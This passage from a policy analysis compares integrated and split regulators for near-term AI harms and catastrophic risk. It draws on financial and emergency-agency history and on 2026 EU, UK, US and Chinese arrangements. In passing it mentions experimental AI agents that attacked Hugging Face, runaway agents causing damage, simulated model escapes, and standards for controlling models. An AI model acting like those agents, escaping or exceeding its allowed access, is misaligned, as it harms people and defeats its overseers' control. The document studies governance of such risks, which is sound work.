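| Equal | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Twice as much | 67 | 33 | 94 |
| Four times as much | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Nine times as much | 90 | 10 | 60 |
| A quarter as much | 20 | 80 | 80 |

The director's bias wastes little of the agency's capacity when it is mild, but a large part when it is strong. The logarithm may make the losses look too small, since a laboratory that needs 30 specialists might be useless with 20. It also means the director never abandons a mission completely, though real directors sometimes do.

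### When an agency has many goals

Legislatures seldom pay agency heads a commission, but they can reward or punish an agency by changing its budget or powers, or by calling an unpleasant hearing. The legal scholar Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, therefore applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning to US agencies. He predicts that an agency will neglect a goal that is hard to measure and conflicts with an easily measured one. This can happen even if the staff are neither lazy nor captured by industry and want exactly what Congress wants. Congress can't be sure of their motives, so it judges the agency by what it can measure, and the agency shifts its effort accordingly.

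Biber's main example is the US Forest Service, which has to provide timber, recreation, grazing and clean water and also protect wildlife. Timber sales are easy to measure, while rare animals are hard to count, partly because many of them hide. For decades the service favoured timber, and its foresters' professional training and habits reinforced this preference, so it was slow even to collect information about wildlife. Many observers credit lawsuits under the Endangered Species Act with forcing the service to change.

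Biber also considers whether there was a problem at all, since Congress kept asking for more timber during budget negotiations and the service may partly have been doing what it was told. An AI agency that neglected catastrophic risk might likewise be giving legislators what they wanted. Reorganising it would then do little good, because the same legislators would set the budget of whatever replaced it.

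On this theory, whether two goals help or hinder each other matters as much as whether they can be measured. When both missions use the same tests of frontier models, more work on one advances the other. Crowding out is more likely between tasks that produce nothing both missions can use, such as settling claims from rejected job applicants and rehearsing for an emergency.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract people?

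The complaint that existential risk draws attention away from present harms is partly a testable claim about psychology. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one.

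Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the writing style consistent across topics, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

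The existential headlines made people more concerned about existential risk without reducing their concern about immediate harms. On a scale from 1 to 5, the headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risk by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12 increase was no longer statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

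One result hinted at crowding out. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10. After correction, this difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. In the larger third experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance.

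This is fairly good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. It is much weaker evidence about agencies, because a participant can rate both risks 8 out of 10, but a director who assigns an engineer to one mission has to take that engineer away from the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, similarly concludes that the experiments count against a simple distraction effect in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

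The experiments suggest that a director might get more public credit for addressing immediate harms. Participants in every group of the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophic ones, and more likely to do so. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, reports that concern about AI rises more after messages about jobs, relationships or mental health than after messages about extinction. An elected politician could reasonably conclude that voters would thank an agency for dealing with chatbots first.

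Government agendas are closer to the behaviour of agencies, and the evidence from them is mixed. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, a few months after prominent scientists had warned of extinction, covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as dangerous models. At the Bletchley summit days later, most of the discussions of risk were about frontier AI. Its British organisers said that other international talks and national governments were better placed to handle present harms.

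An agency's purpose can also exclude one kind of risk before anyone draws up a budget. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) considers what would happen if "AI safety" meant only preventing future catastrophes. Research on present harms would automatically get lower priority, and the people who understood those harms would have no place in political discussions of safety. Developers could also talk a lot about safety while resisting effective rules. This concern is one reason people argued over Britain's 2025 decision to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

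### The bank that nobody visited

Financial regulators have combined a similar pair of missions for decades. Conduct regulation protects customers from bad treatment, such as misleading sales. Prudential regulation checks that a bank has enough capital and ready cash to survive trouble. Misleading sales harm people in many separate cases, as AI's near-term harms do, whereas a failing bank can bring down others and damage a whole economy.

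Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) did both jobs for banks, insurers and most other financial firms. Parliament had given it four objectives: maintaining market confidence, promoting public understanding, protecting consumers and fighting financial crime. None explicitly included the stability of the banking system.

Northern Rock was a mortgage lender that had grown quickly by borrowing from financial markets instead of relying mainly on savers' deposits. When it became hard to borrow from those markets in August 2007, the bank began to run out of cash, and in September customers queued outside its branches to withdraw their savings. On 17 September the Treasury announced a guarantee for depositors. It later extended the guarantees, which covered up to £51 billion of the bank's liabilities, according to the National Audit Office (2009). The government nationalised the bank in February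 2008.

About eighteen months before the run on Northern Rock, an FSA panel decided that the bank needed only the lightest supervision and lengthened the gap between its major reviews from two years to three (The CFO, *Risk lessons from the FSA*, 2008). After the collapse, the FSA's internal auditors investigated what had gone wrong. *The blame game* (Moore, 2008) reports that supervisors held only eight regular meetings with the bank between January 2005 and 9 August 2007, compared with an average of 43 for the five largest retail banks. None of the eight took place in 2005 and only one in 2006. Five were held on a single day, and two were telephone calls.

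Until June 2006, the department that supervised Northern Rock dealt mainly with insurance companies. The bank then moved to a team whose only other major company was also an insurer. It was grouped with other deposit-taking banks only in February 2007, six months before the crisis. Supervisors did not have to give the panels that assessed its risk any developed financial analysis, so the panels had no way to see how unusual its borrowing was.

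Some of this looks like crowding out, and the auditors recommended more attention to prudential supervision, including whether banks had enough cash. But the four main failings they identified sound like ordinary bad management: supervisors hadn't followed up on the bank's weaknesses, managers hadn't checked the supervisors, the team was too small, and nobody had made full use of the available information. The auditors considered Northern Rock an extreme case, not typical of how the FSA supervised important firms. The FSA's board added that proper supervision might not have changed the outcome, according to Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*. The economists Mayes and Wood, in *Lessons from the Northern Rock Episode*, also treat the affair as a failure of implementation. They advise other countries to look at their deposit insurance and their procedures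 for handling troubled banks, which a government can improve without reorganising its regulators.

The better evidence for crowding out comes from the *Turner Review*, which Adair Turner, the new chairman of the Financial Services Authority, published in March 2009. Turner wrote that the balance between conduct and prudential regulation "now appears biased towards the former", at least for banks, and warned that conduct work may crowd out prudential work "particularly in good economic times", when a financial crisis seems remote. This is very close to the invented agency, with the director's credit depending on the state of the economy.

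Turner gave other causes too. Before the crisis, the FSA generally trusted markets to correct themselves and managers to know their own risks. The prudential staff it did have were busy with Basel II, a new international standard on bank capital, and so paid too little attention to whether banks could raise cash. Separating consumer protection would not have prevented this, because one prudential task had crowded out another. The FSA had also made major improvements to the prudential supervision of insurers between 2002 and 2004, while it was also responsible for conduct.

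The FSA had too many jobs, but there was also a gap between it and the other bodies that shared responsibility for financial stability. In *Banking Supervision and Regulation*, a House of Lords committee found in 2009 that the FSA had concentrated on conduct of business, and that nobody was clearly in charge among the FSA, the Treasury and the Bank of England. Turner told Prospect that the Bank had focused on monetary policy and the FSA on individual firms, and that "somewhere between the big picture got lost".

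The coalition government that took office in May 2010 blamed the regulatory structure it had inherited, telling Parliament that June that "fundamental flaws in its architecture" had contributed to the failure of the banks (Hansard, 2010). A new government had an obvious interest in saying so, but the Lords committee had already reached a similar view of the division of roles. On 1 April 2013 two regulators replaced the FSA, separating the treatment of customers, which went to the Financial Conduct Authority, from the soundness of banks and insurers, which went to the Prudential Regulation Authority. The reform also combined prudential regulation with the monitoring of risks to the whole system, since the new prudential regulator was part of the Bank of England, where a Financial Policy Committee watched for those risks.

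### Terrorism before hurricanes

President Jimmy Carter created the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in 1979 to handle both civil defence and disaster relief. In the 1980s it spent heavily on preparing for nuclear war, which crowded out work on more common disasters. After FEMA responded badly to Hurricane Andrew in 1992, a new director, James Lee Witt, reorganised it to prepare for disasters of any kind.

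In March 2003 FEMA joined the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress had created after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The department combined 22 agencies and about 180,000 employees, while FEMA had roughly 2,500 permanent posts. The department's founding law listed preventing terrorist attacks as its first duty.

The department's grants and planning soon focused mainly on terrorism. In July 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported that nearly three of every four grant dollars for police, firefighters and other emergency workers that year were available through three programmes explicitly aimed at terrorism. Twelve of the fifteen scenarios that the department used for national planning were terrorist attacks. The other three were a hurricane, an earthquake and an influenza pandemic.

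Meanwhile, FEMA was short of people and influence. A Senate investigation later found that about 15 to 20% of its permanent posts were vacant. In 2004 FEMA had run an exercise in which a fictional hurricane, Pam, flooded New Orleans, but a lack of money delayed the follow-up work. In July 2005 the department announced it would move FEMA's remaining work on preparedness to a separate office. Hurricane Katrina struck on August 29, flooded most of New Orleans and killed well over a thousand people. The federal response was slow and confused.

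The grants are strong evidence that the department put terrorism first, but it is harder to show that this priority caused the failure after Katrina. The flood walls belonged to the Army Corps of Engineers, state and city officials made serious mistakes, and FEMA's director had little background in emergency management. FEMA had also coped with four hurricanes in Florida in 2004, after joining the department. The Senate committee concluded that FEMA had never been ready for a catastrophe the size of Katrina, even before the merger.

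Congress considered making FEMA independent again but kept it in the Department of Homeland Security. The Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of October 2006 returned the preparedness work and the main grants to FEMA. It required FEMA's head to have experience in emergency management and allowed the head to advise the president directly during a disaster. The act also made FEMA a distinct entity within the department and restricted the secretary's power to take away its staff, assets or functions.

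The FSA gave less attention to the risk of a rare collapse because it was busy with routine consumer protection. Homeland Security diverted money from preparing for storms that come every year to countering terrorism, a rare but dreaded threat. In each case the favoured mission was the one politicians cared about most at the time. An integrated AI body might therefore neglect frontier testing when there are many chatbot complaints and no major incidents, then neglect hiring discrimination after an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

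### Promotion against safety

The US Atomic Energy Commission, which people often bring up in arguments about mixed mandates, both developed nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics argued that this made it a poor safety regulator, since strict rules could slow the industry it was supposed to build. This was a conflict between promotion and safety rather than between two kinds of risk. In 1974 Congress gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and moved research and development into what became the Department of Energy, as Biber recounts.

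A closer AI parallel to the atomic case would be a ministry that subsidised a country's AI companies and also decided whether their models were safe to release. Near-term harms and catastrophic risk compete for staff, but both are safety missions, and one can succeed without the other failing. The atomic case is a good reason to keep an AI regulator away from industrial policy, but a much weaker reason to have separate regulators for hiring software and pathogens.

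### Is the mixed mandate to blame?

The FSA and FEMA are famous because something went wrong. Many agencies with several missions never have a disaster that leads anyone to examine their structure, so looking only at notorious cases will exaggerate the danger.

Integrated bodies do better in broader comparisons. In *Is One Watchdog Better Than Three?*, a 2006 International Monetary Fund working paper, Martin Čihák and Richard Podpiera compared financial supervisors in many countries, using assessments of how well each country complied with international standards. After adjusting for each country's level of development, they found that full integration was associated with better supervision of insurance and securities and with more consistent supervision across different kinds of firm. It was not associated with a significant reduction in supervisory staff.

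The study has two large limits. Countries chose their own structures, so governments already good at supervision may have been more likely to integrate. The assessments also measured whether supervisors met the standards of the day, not whether their banks would survive. They were done before the financial crisis, at a time when the FSA was still, on paper, one of the most admired regulators in the world.

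The *Turner Review* found no clear connection between a country's structure of financial supervision and how well it came through the crisis. Spain, where the central bank supervised banks, and Canada, which had a separate prudential regulator, had both suffered less by early 2009, though Spain's banks got into serious trouble later. This comparison is more about the role of the central bank than about consumer protection. The Netherlands is a more direct test because it had separated conduct from prudential supervision years before the crisis. The Dutch state still had to nationalise the Dutch parts of Fortis, a large banking group, in October 2008.

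Christopher Carrigan argues in *Structured to Fail?* (2017) that people blame mixed mandates too readily after a disaster. His main case is the Minerals Management Service, which collected royalties from offshore oil companies and also regulated their safety. When the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, killing eleven workers and causing an enormous oil spill, critics said the service had put revenue ahead of safety, and the government broke it up. Carrigan points out that largely separate parts of the service already handled revenue collection and offshore regulation. He thinks the service's leniency came more from years of political demand for domestic oil, which a regulator with only one mission would also have faced.

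He also finds that agencies that combine regulation with other work tend to perform worse than those that only regulate. But governments often combine tasks because the tasks need close coordination, and such tasks may be harder to do well under any arrangement. A low score for a combined agency therefore doesn't show that two agencies would have scored higher.

Splitting the work between agencies also causes problems. Biber thinks it would be "just plain silly" to have separate agencies for logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same land. They would constantly have to settle conflicts, and if the government set up another agency to do that, the new agency would face all the competing goals again. Two AI regulators could have similar trouble if one told a developer to make a model refuse fewer medical questions and the other wanted the same model to refuse more questions about viruses.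 *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) calls coordination an inevitable challenge when Congress gives related duties to several agencies. After 2013 large British banks had to answer to two regulators, so Parliament gave both a legal duty to coordinate and required them to keep a written agreement about how. The FSA, the Bank and the Treasury had a written agreement under the earlier system too, but UK Parliament's *Lords publish banking supervision and regulation report* (2009) records the committee's complaint that it did not define their roles well enough.

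The invented agency gives a rough idea of when a split is worthwhile. Suppose two separate agencies need 10 of the 100 staff for duplicate lawyers, managers and liaison work, which leaves 45 for each mission. Together they do as well as a single agency of 90 that divides its staff evenly. A single agency of 100 whose director favours near-term harms by four to one does only as well as an evenly divided agency of 80, so splitting it would help. With a two-to-one bias, it does as well as an evenly divided agency of 94, so splitting it would make things worse. If separation used up more than 20 staff, even the agency with the four-to-one bias would do better than two separate ones.

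The calculation also depends on the legislature funding the two agencies equally. If legislators share the director's bias, they may give one agency 72 of the remaining 90 staff and the other 18. The country would then have the original imbalance as well as the extra lawyers. The imbalance would at least be public, since anyone could read the two budgets.

### Protected budgets and separate duties

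A government can also try to prevent crowding out without splitting the agency, by using a protected budget, which is money or staff that the director may use for only one mission. If the law reserved 40 of the invented agency's 100 posts for catastrophic risk, the director who wanted an 80–20 split would have to accept 60–40. That would be as good as an evenly split agency with 98 posts, so the minimum would remove nearly all of the loss even though the legislature didn't set it at exactly the right level.

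FEMA's experience is a reason to protect both missions. The law could reserve 40 posts for each and let the director move the other 20 as events required. The split could never be more uneven than 60 to 40, whether the latest scandal involved a chatbot or a runaway agent. A larger reserve would leave less room to respond to a real change. If near-term harms became four times as important as catastrophic risk to society, and not only to the director, the right split would be 80 to 20, which the rule would forbid.

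Reserved posts may also stay empty. If a fifth of the 40 posts for catastrophic risk were vacant, as a fifth of FEMA's permanent posts were, only 32 people would be doing the work. Specialists who can test frontier models are expensive, and a director who didn't care much about the mission could leave the posts open or fill them with people who lacked the skills. A budget rule also can't make senior managers read the team's warnings.

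A department can divert money from an agency within it despite legal protections. In 2019 the Department of Homeland Security told Congress that it would move $155 million from FEMA's disaster relief fund to pay for temporary immigration courts on the Mexican border. The 2006 act restricted the secretary's power over FEMA's functions, but the department's annual funding law allowed transfers of money. An AI agency's founding law would have to prohibit such transfers, and later budgets could allow them again.

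Separate statutory duties are a second safeguard. A law might give the agency one duty to reduce near-term harms and another to reduce catastrophic risk, and require a yearly report on each. An auditor or a court could then ask directly about a neglected duty. The FSA might have noticed weaknesses across the banking system sooner if one of its four objectives had explicitly included the system's stability.

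But a vague duty has little effect. The law that created the Department of Homeland Security required it not to diminish or neglect functions not directly connected with security, yet FEMA was still weakened. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 is more specific, requiring federal agencies to study the environmental effects of any major action before they take it. By 2002 they were producing about 500 full statements and 50,000 shorter assessments a year, and Biber says the act has profoundly affected how most agencies make decisions. A comparable rule for an AI agency might require it to assess in writing how any large transfer of staff would affect each of its missions. However, agencies can comply with such rules mechanically, and the rules can create a lot of paperwork.

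The hardest thing to protect is a regulator's willingness to act despite opposition. In *Banking Crisis regulation and supervision*, a House of Commons committee said in 2009 that the FSA had to develop the confidence to take unpopular decisions in the next boom, against both the industry and politicians. An AI regulator would need the same confidence to delay a popular model because of a worrying test result before anything had gone wrong.

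Better measurement could help, since crowding out depends on one mission appearing to produce nothing. An agency could report how many dangerous abilities it had found in AI models before release, or how long it took to contain a simulated escape. But if its budget depended on those figures, it would have a reason to choose easy tests, much as the teacher in Greenville gave out the answers. Outside specialists could set the tests and keep the details secret until the tests began, so that the agency couldn't prepare for them.

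## How have governments divided these duties at home?

Most governments have avoided the director's dilemma so far by leaving near-term harms with existing agencies and setting up something fairly small for frontier models. The European Union, Britain, the United States and China have each drawn the line in a different place, as of December 2026:

| | Biased hiring tool | Dangerous frontier model | Disagreements between agencies |
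|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | National authorities, under older laws until the AI Act's rules apply in December 2027 | The AI Office, part of the European Commission | The Commission, then the EU's courts |
| United Kingdom | Equality and data protection regulators, employment tribunals | The AI Security Institute, which tests models but does not regulate them | Voluntary coordination, then ministers |
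| United States | Mainly state agencies and private lawsuits | A federal testing centre without binding powers, plus a few states | Courts, unless Congress overrides state law |
| China | Labour authorities and the internet regulator | Several ministries and standards bodies | The central government and the Communist Party leadership |

### The EU: one law, two supervisors

The EU's AI Act covers both kinds of risk, but different offices enforce it. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. National market surveillance authorities, the kind of office that also orders unsafe toys to be withdrawn from sale, supervise most high-risk uses, including hiring, credit and exam marking.

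The EU's strictest duties for models apply to those trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Their developers must assess and reduce severe risks. Signatories to the Commission's voluntary code must examine four in particular: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties through its AI Office. It can demand documents, test a model, order the developer to fix or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

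The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but only some of them worked on supervision. Others promoted AI research, robotics and start-ups. Critics disliked the same combination of promotion and safety in the US Atomic Energy Commission, though the AI Office keeps the two in separate units.

The boundary between the AI Office and the national authorities depends more on who built a product than on the kind of harm. Under the 2026 amendments, the office generally supervises an application if the same company made both the application and the general-purpose model it runs on, with exceptions for areas such as policing and banking. The office would supervise both ChatGPT and its underlying model, for example. If Workday built a hiring tool on another company's model, a national authority would supervise the tool and could ask the AI Office to obtain information that the model's developer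 refused to hand over. If one country ordered a product off the market and another objected, the Commission would decide whether the order was justified. None of the other three arrangements has such a clear procedure for disputes.

The amendments also changed the timetable. The rules for high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026, but in late 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. *Setting the standards for AI* (Mulrenan, 2026) reports that Amnesty International objected that this would delay the rules by 16 months and weaken protection against discrimination. Employers and makers of hiring software now have until 2 December 2027, and makers of AI built into products such as machinery have until August 2028. The powers over general-purpose models started on schedule. So even under a single law, protection against a common near-term harm fell well behind protection against catastrophic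 risk.

The two parts of the law have different supervisors, so the delay does not look like crowding out. Sönke Lund, a lawyer whom Mulrenan interviewed, attributed it to industry pressure. The technical standards that companies would need were also late, and many member states had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. During the delay, rejected applicants can still use older equality and data protection laws. The amendments also strengthened one near-term protection by banning AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent.

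The AI Office, too, has a gap in its authority over catastrophic risks. The Act mostly exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Companies that signed the code have promised to assess risks throughout development, but it is doubtful whether the office could have punished a developer for experimental agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

### Britain: what left the institute's remit

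Britain has relied on existing regulators. Robert Dickens, another lawyer in Mulrenan's article, says each regulator applies five government principles (safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and redress) to its own sector and decides when to enforce them.

This can work for a harm that an old law describes well. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier for Uber Eats, lost access to the app in 2021 after its facial recognition checks repeatedly failed to match him. He brought a discrimination claim, which the Equality and Human Rights Commission helped pay for, and Uber settled in 2024. The process took about three years, and no tribunal ruled on whether the software discriminated.

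Dividing these duties works less well when a harm falls between two definitions. In January 2026 people used Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce sexualised images of real women and children. Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation into X, the social network where many of the images appeared. But Ofcom said in February that it could not investigate illegal images made with the separate Grok app, because the Online Safety Act did not cover every kind of chatbot. Ministers promised to change the law.

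The UK's AI Safety Institute began in November 2023 with research plans that included dangerous capabilities and loss of control, as well as effects on society such as biased outputs and discrimination. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in the same announcement that the institute's work would not change.

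Kyle was partly right. The change removed bias from the institute's work but left much of its other work on near-term harms in place. The institute got a new team for criminal misuse, which includes near-term harms such as fraud and child abuse images. It also kept studying how chatbots affect their users. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that a third of the British people surveyed had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, and 4% did so every day.

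Britain's equality commission still has legal responsibility for bias, but it has much less money than the institute. Its core budget has been about £17 million a year for all its work on equality and human rights, while the institute has had about £66 million a year for AI alone. The commission can support a courier like Manjang after the event, but it has no team that examines unreleased frontier models for bias, as the institute once planned to do. It also does not belong to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, where the regulators of communications, competition, data protection and finance coordinate their work on AI. The forum cannot overrule any of its four members.

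The institute cannot stop a model's release. It tests models by agreement with their developers, and it was never meant to be a regulator.

### The United States: a centre with three names

The Commerce Department set up the American equivalent, the US AI Safety Institute, in 2023 and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

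The US AI Safety Institute's mandate narrowed in 2025. In March, *Wired* reported that new instructions to the institute's outside partners had dropped any mention of AI fairness and asked for work on reducing "ideological bias" instead. In June, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

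The centre's narrow mandate did not keep politics away from it. According to an Associated Press report carried by PBS News, officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. The public also has little means of judging the tests. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Whitford (2026) reports in *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House* that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, called the existing federal arrangements "ad hoc, opaque and blunt".

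The administration has taken severe risks more seriously since April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattacks. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes a remarkable shift among officials who had spent months dismissing such concerns. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the White House issued an executive order and an accord with the industry on 29 September, while the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter in October. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, recount that at its first meeting the task force asked Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, to set up incident reporting and commissioned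 a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. The report's subjects do not include consumer harms.

On 3 December, the task force and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of the non-binding accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Company board reviews and standards for controlling models are due in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). A company would not break the law by missing a deadline.

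By contrast, federal enforcement against near-term harms has weakened. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which had supported Derek Mobley against Workday, still has authority over hiring. But in April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to disparate impact cases, in which a practice looks neutral but harms one group more than others. By the end of September, the commission was closing complaints that rested only on such claims. Hidden bias in software usually takes this form, and Mobley's age claim depends on showing disparate impact. Private lawyers and state agencies can still bring these cases.

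States have therefore ended up with much of both missions. They enforce consumer and civil rights laws, and California and New York have passed laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), California proposed going further in November 2026, with emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories. The federal government has mostly opposed such laws. But *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of agreement on one requirement, that developers write and publish a safety framework.

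### What Congress tried to combine

Congress came close to considering both missions together in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan circulated a draft of the Great American AI Act. It combined rules for frontier developers with provisions on fraud, education, the workforce, whistleblowers and the energy use of data centres, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* explains. The draft would have overridden several state laws on frontier developers but not those on companion chatbots.

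Unlike the laws of California and New York, the draft did not require a catastrophe to be a "single incident", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Harm from a biased hiring tool would probably still not have counted as a catastrophe, since the rules were for frontier developers.

Most of the opposition was to the draft's overriding of state laws. ArcaMax reported that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, told reporters that state laws did far more for child safety and consumers than the draft did. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework anybody had proposed for frontier safety, but that it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws.

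*Congress moves at tech pace* notes that seven weeks after the draft, its sponsors introduced only the frontier part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* says the July version would have given federal rules precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, and left the deployment and use of AI largely to the states. This divides duties by stage, with the federal government responsible for how companies build frontier models and the states for how people use them.

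Dropping the other subjects made the bill quicker to introduce, but it has not passed. It was still in committee in September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Narrow bills have stalled too. A committee approved one to write the federal testing centre into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026), but by mid-September none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committees over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

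Four later proposals would each create a new federal authority. None of them is law.

| Proposal | New authority | Main method |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised in November (Trahan) | Regulator in the Commerce Department | Independent organisations check models; no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Regulator in the Commerce Department | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
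| SAFE AI Act, a draft (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Regulator in the Commerce Department | Government evaluators work inside companies and test against binding standards |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Department of Artificial Intelligence | A ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development |

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would put a regulator in the Commerce Department. All three would let the government block a dangerous model, and none would override stronger state laws. The bills are about frontier models, so a job applicant rejected by an AI system would still take a complaint to a state agency or a court.

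The SAFE AI Act would do the most about accidents like the one in July, because its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. That might help the victim of a runaway agent whether the damage was a stolen salary or a national blackout, so the liability rule covers both near-term and catastrophic harms without assigning them to one agency. Hashim and colleagues consider the Act the strongest of the three, but note that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost at once.

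Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who announced their ban in September (Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*), are the only ones to propose a new department. It could grow into an integrated body, but the bill's main purpose is to prevent superintelligence. *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026) describes principles from the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell that address "catastrophic risks and other AI harms" together, though it is much easier to cover both in a set of principles than in a budget.

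### China: many ministries under one leadership

China has no general AI law either. It took one off its legislative agenda for 2025 and has continued to write rules for particular uses. The Beijing lawyer He Wei told Mulrenan that Chinese regulators care about what AI generates and how companies label it.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which polices the internet, is the main regulator for the public's use of AI. Companies that offer chatbots to the public must generally register them with it and pass a security assessment. Its 2023 rules on generative AI cover discrimination, privacy and false information, and also forbid content that threatens state power. In December 2025 it proposed rules for companion chatbots that would require a person to take over a conversation if a user talked about suicide. These near-term harms resemble those in the American lawsuits against OpenAI,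 though the Chinese regulator acts before a product reaches the public and the American states sued afterwards.

Other ministries share the work. The industry ministry helps set technical standards, the science ministry oversees research ethics, and the police investigate crimes. Six other bodies signed the 2023 rules with the internet regulator, so they had to settle at least some of their differences first.

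It is less clear who in China is responsible for catastrophic risk. A national standards committee published a revised safety framework in September 2025 that discusses loss of control and help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons alongside bias and job losses. The framework is guidance, and it does not make one ministry responsible for a model that escapes human control. In November 2026 China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). Such standards could cover training and testing, which rules for public chatbots mostly do not. But the announcement was only a plan, and the planning agency is also responsible for economic growth.

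When ministries disagree, China's State Council or the Party leadership can settle the matter. The internet regulator also serves as the office of a Party commission that Xi Jinping leads, which gives it more influence than its formal rank suggests. Decisions from above resolve disputes faster than American courts do, but they leave outsiders with little evidence of which risk took priority.

### Did narrower mandates help?

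The British and American institutes are the nearest thing to an experiment, because both governments renamed them and narrowed their remits in 2025. Chesterman treats the new names as part of a retreat from the safety agenda set at Bletchley Park. The technical work continued at least in Britain, where the institute had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. In October 2026 it published an unflattering account of what models had done during its cybersecurity tests.

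The American centre's legal footing seems to matter more than its scope. Commerce officials could rename and redirect the centre because Congress had never written its duties into law. Its mandate was narrowed, and its staff ended up answering informally to the White House. The British institute already had money, staff and access to models before its own mandate was narrowed, although a government that wants growth may find a security institute easier to defend than one that criticises biased software.

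The evidence that narrowing the institutes' mandates left some harms with no agency to handle them is also mixed. Ofcom could not pursue the Grok app because of how Parliament had defined online services, and a wider mandate for the institute would not have changed that. American job applicants lost federal help because the agency responsible for them changed its priorities. Both countries did lose a government team with the skill and access to test frontier models for bias before release. The EU has not clearly filled this gap, since discrimination is not among the four risks that every signatory to its code must examine.

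These arrangements are too new to rank by results. The EU's powers over general-purpose models are four months old, and its high-risk rules for hiring have not taken effect. Britain narrowed its institute less than two years ago. Models have become much more capable since then, so an institute might have found more dangerous behaviour whatever its mandate. The American government's attitude changed after Mythos even though nobody had reorganised its agencies.

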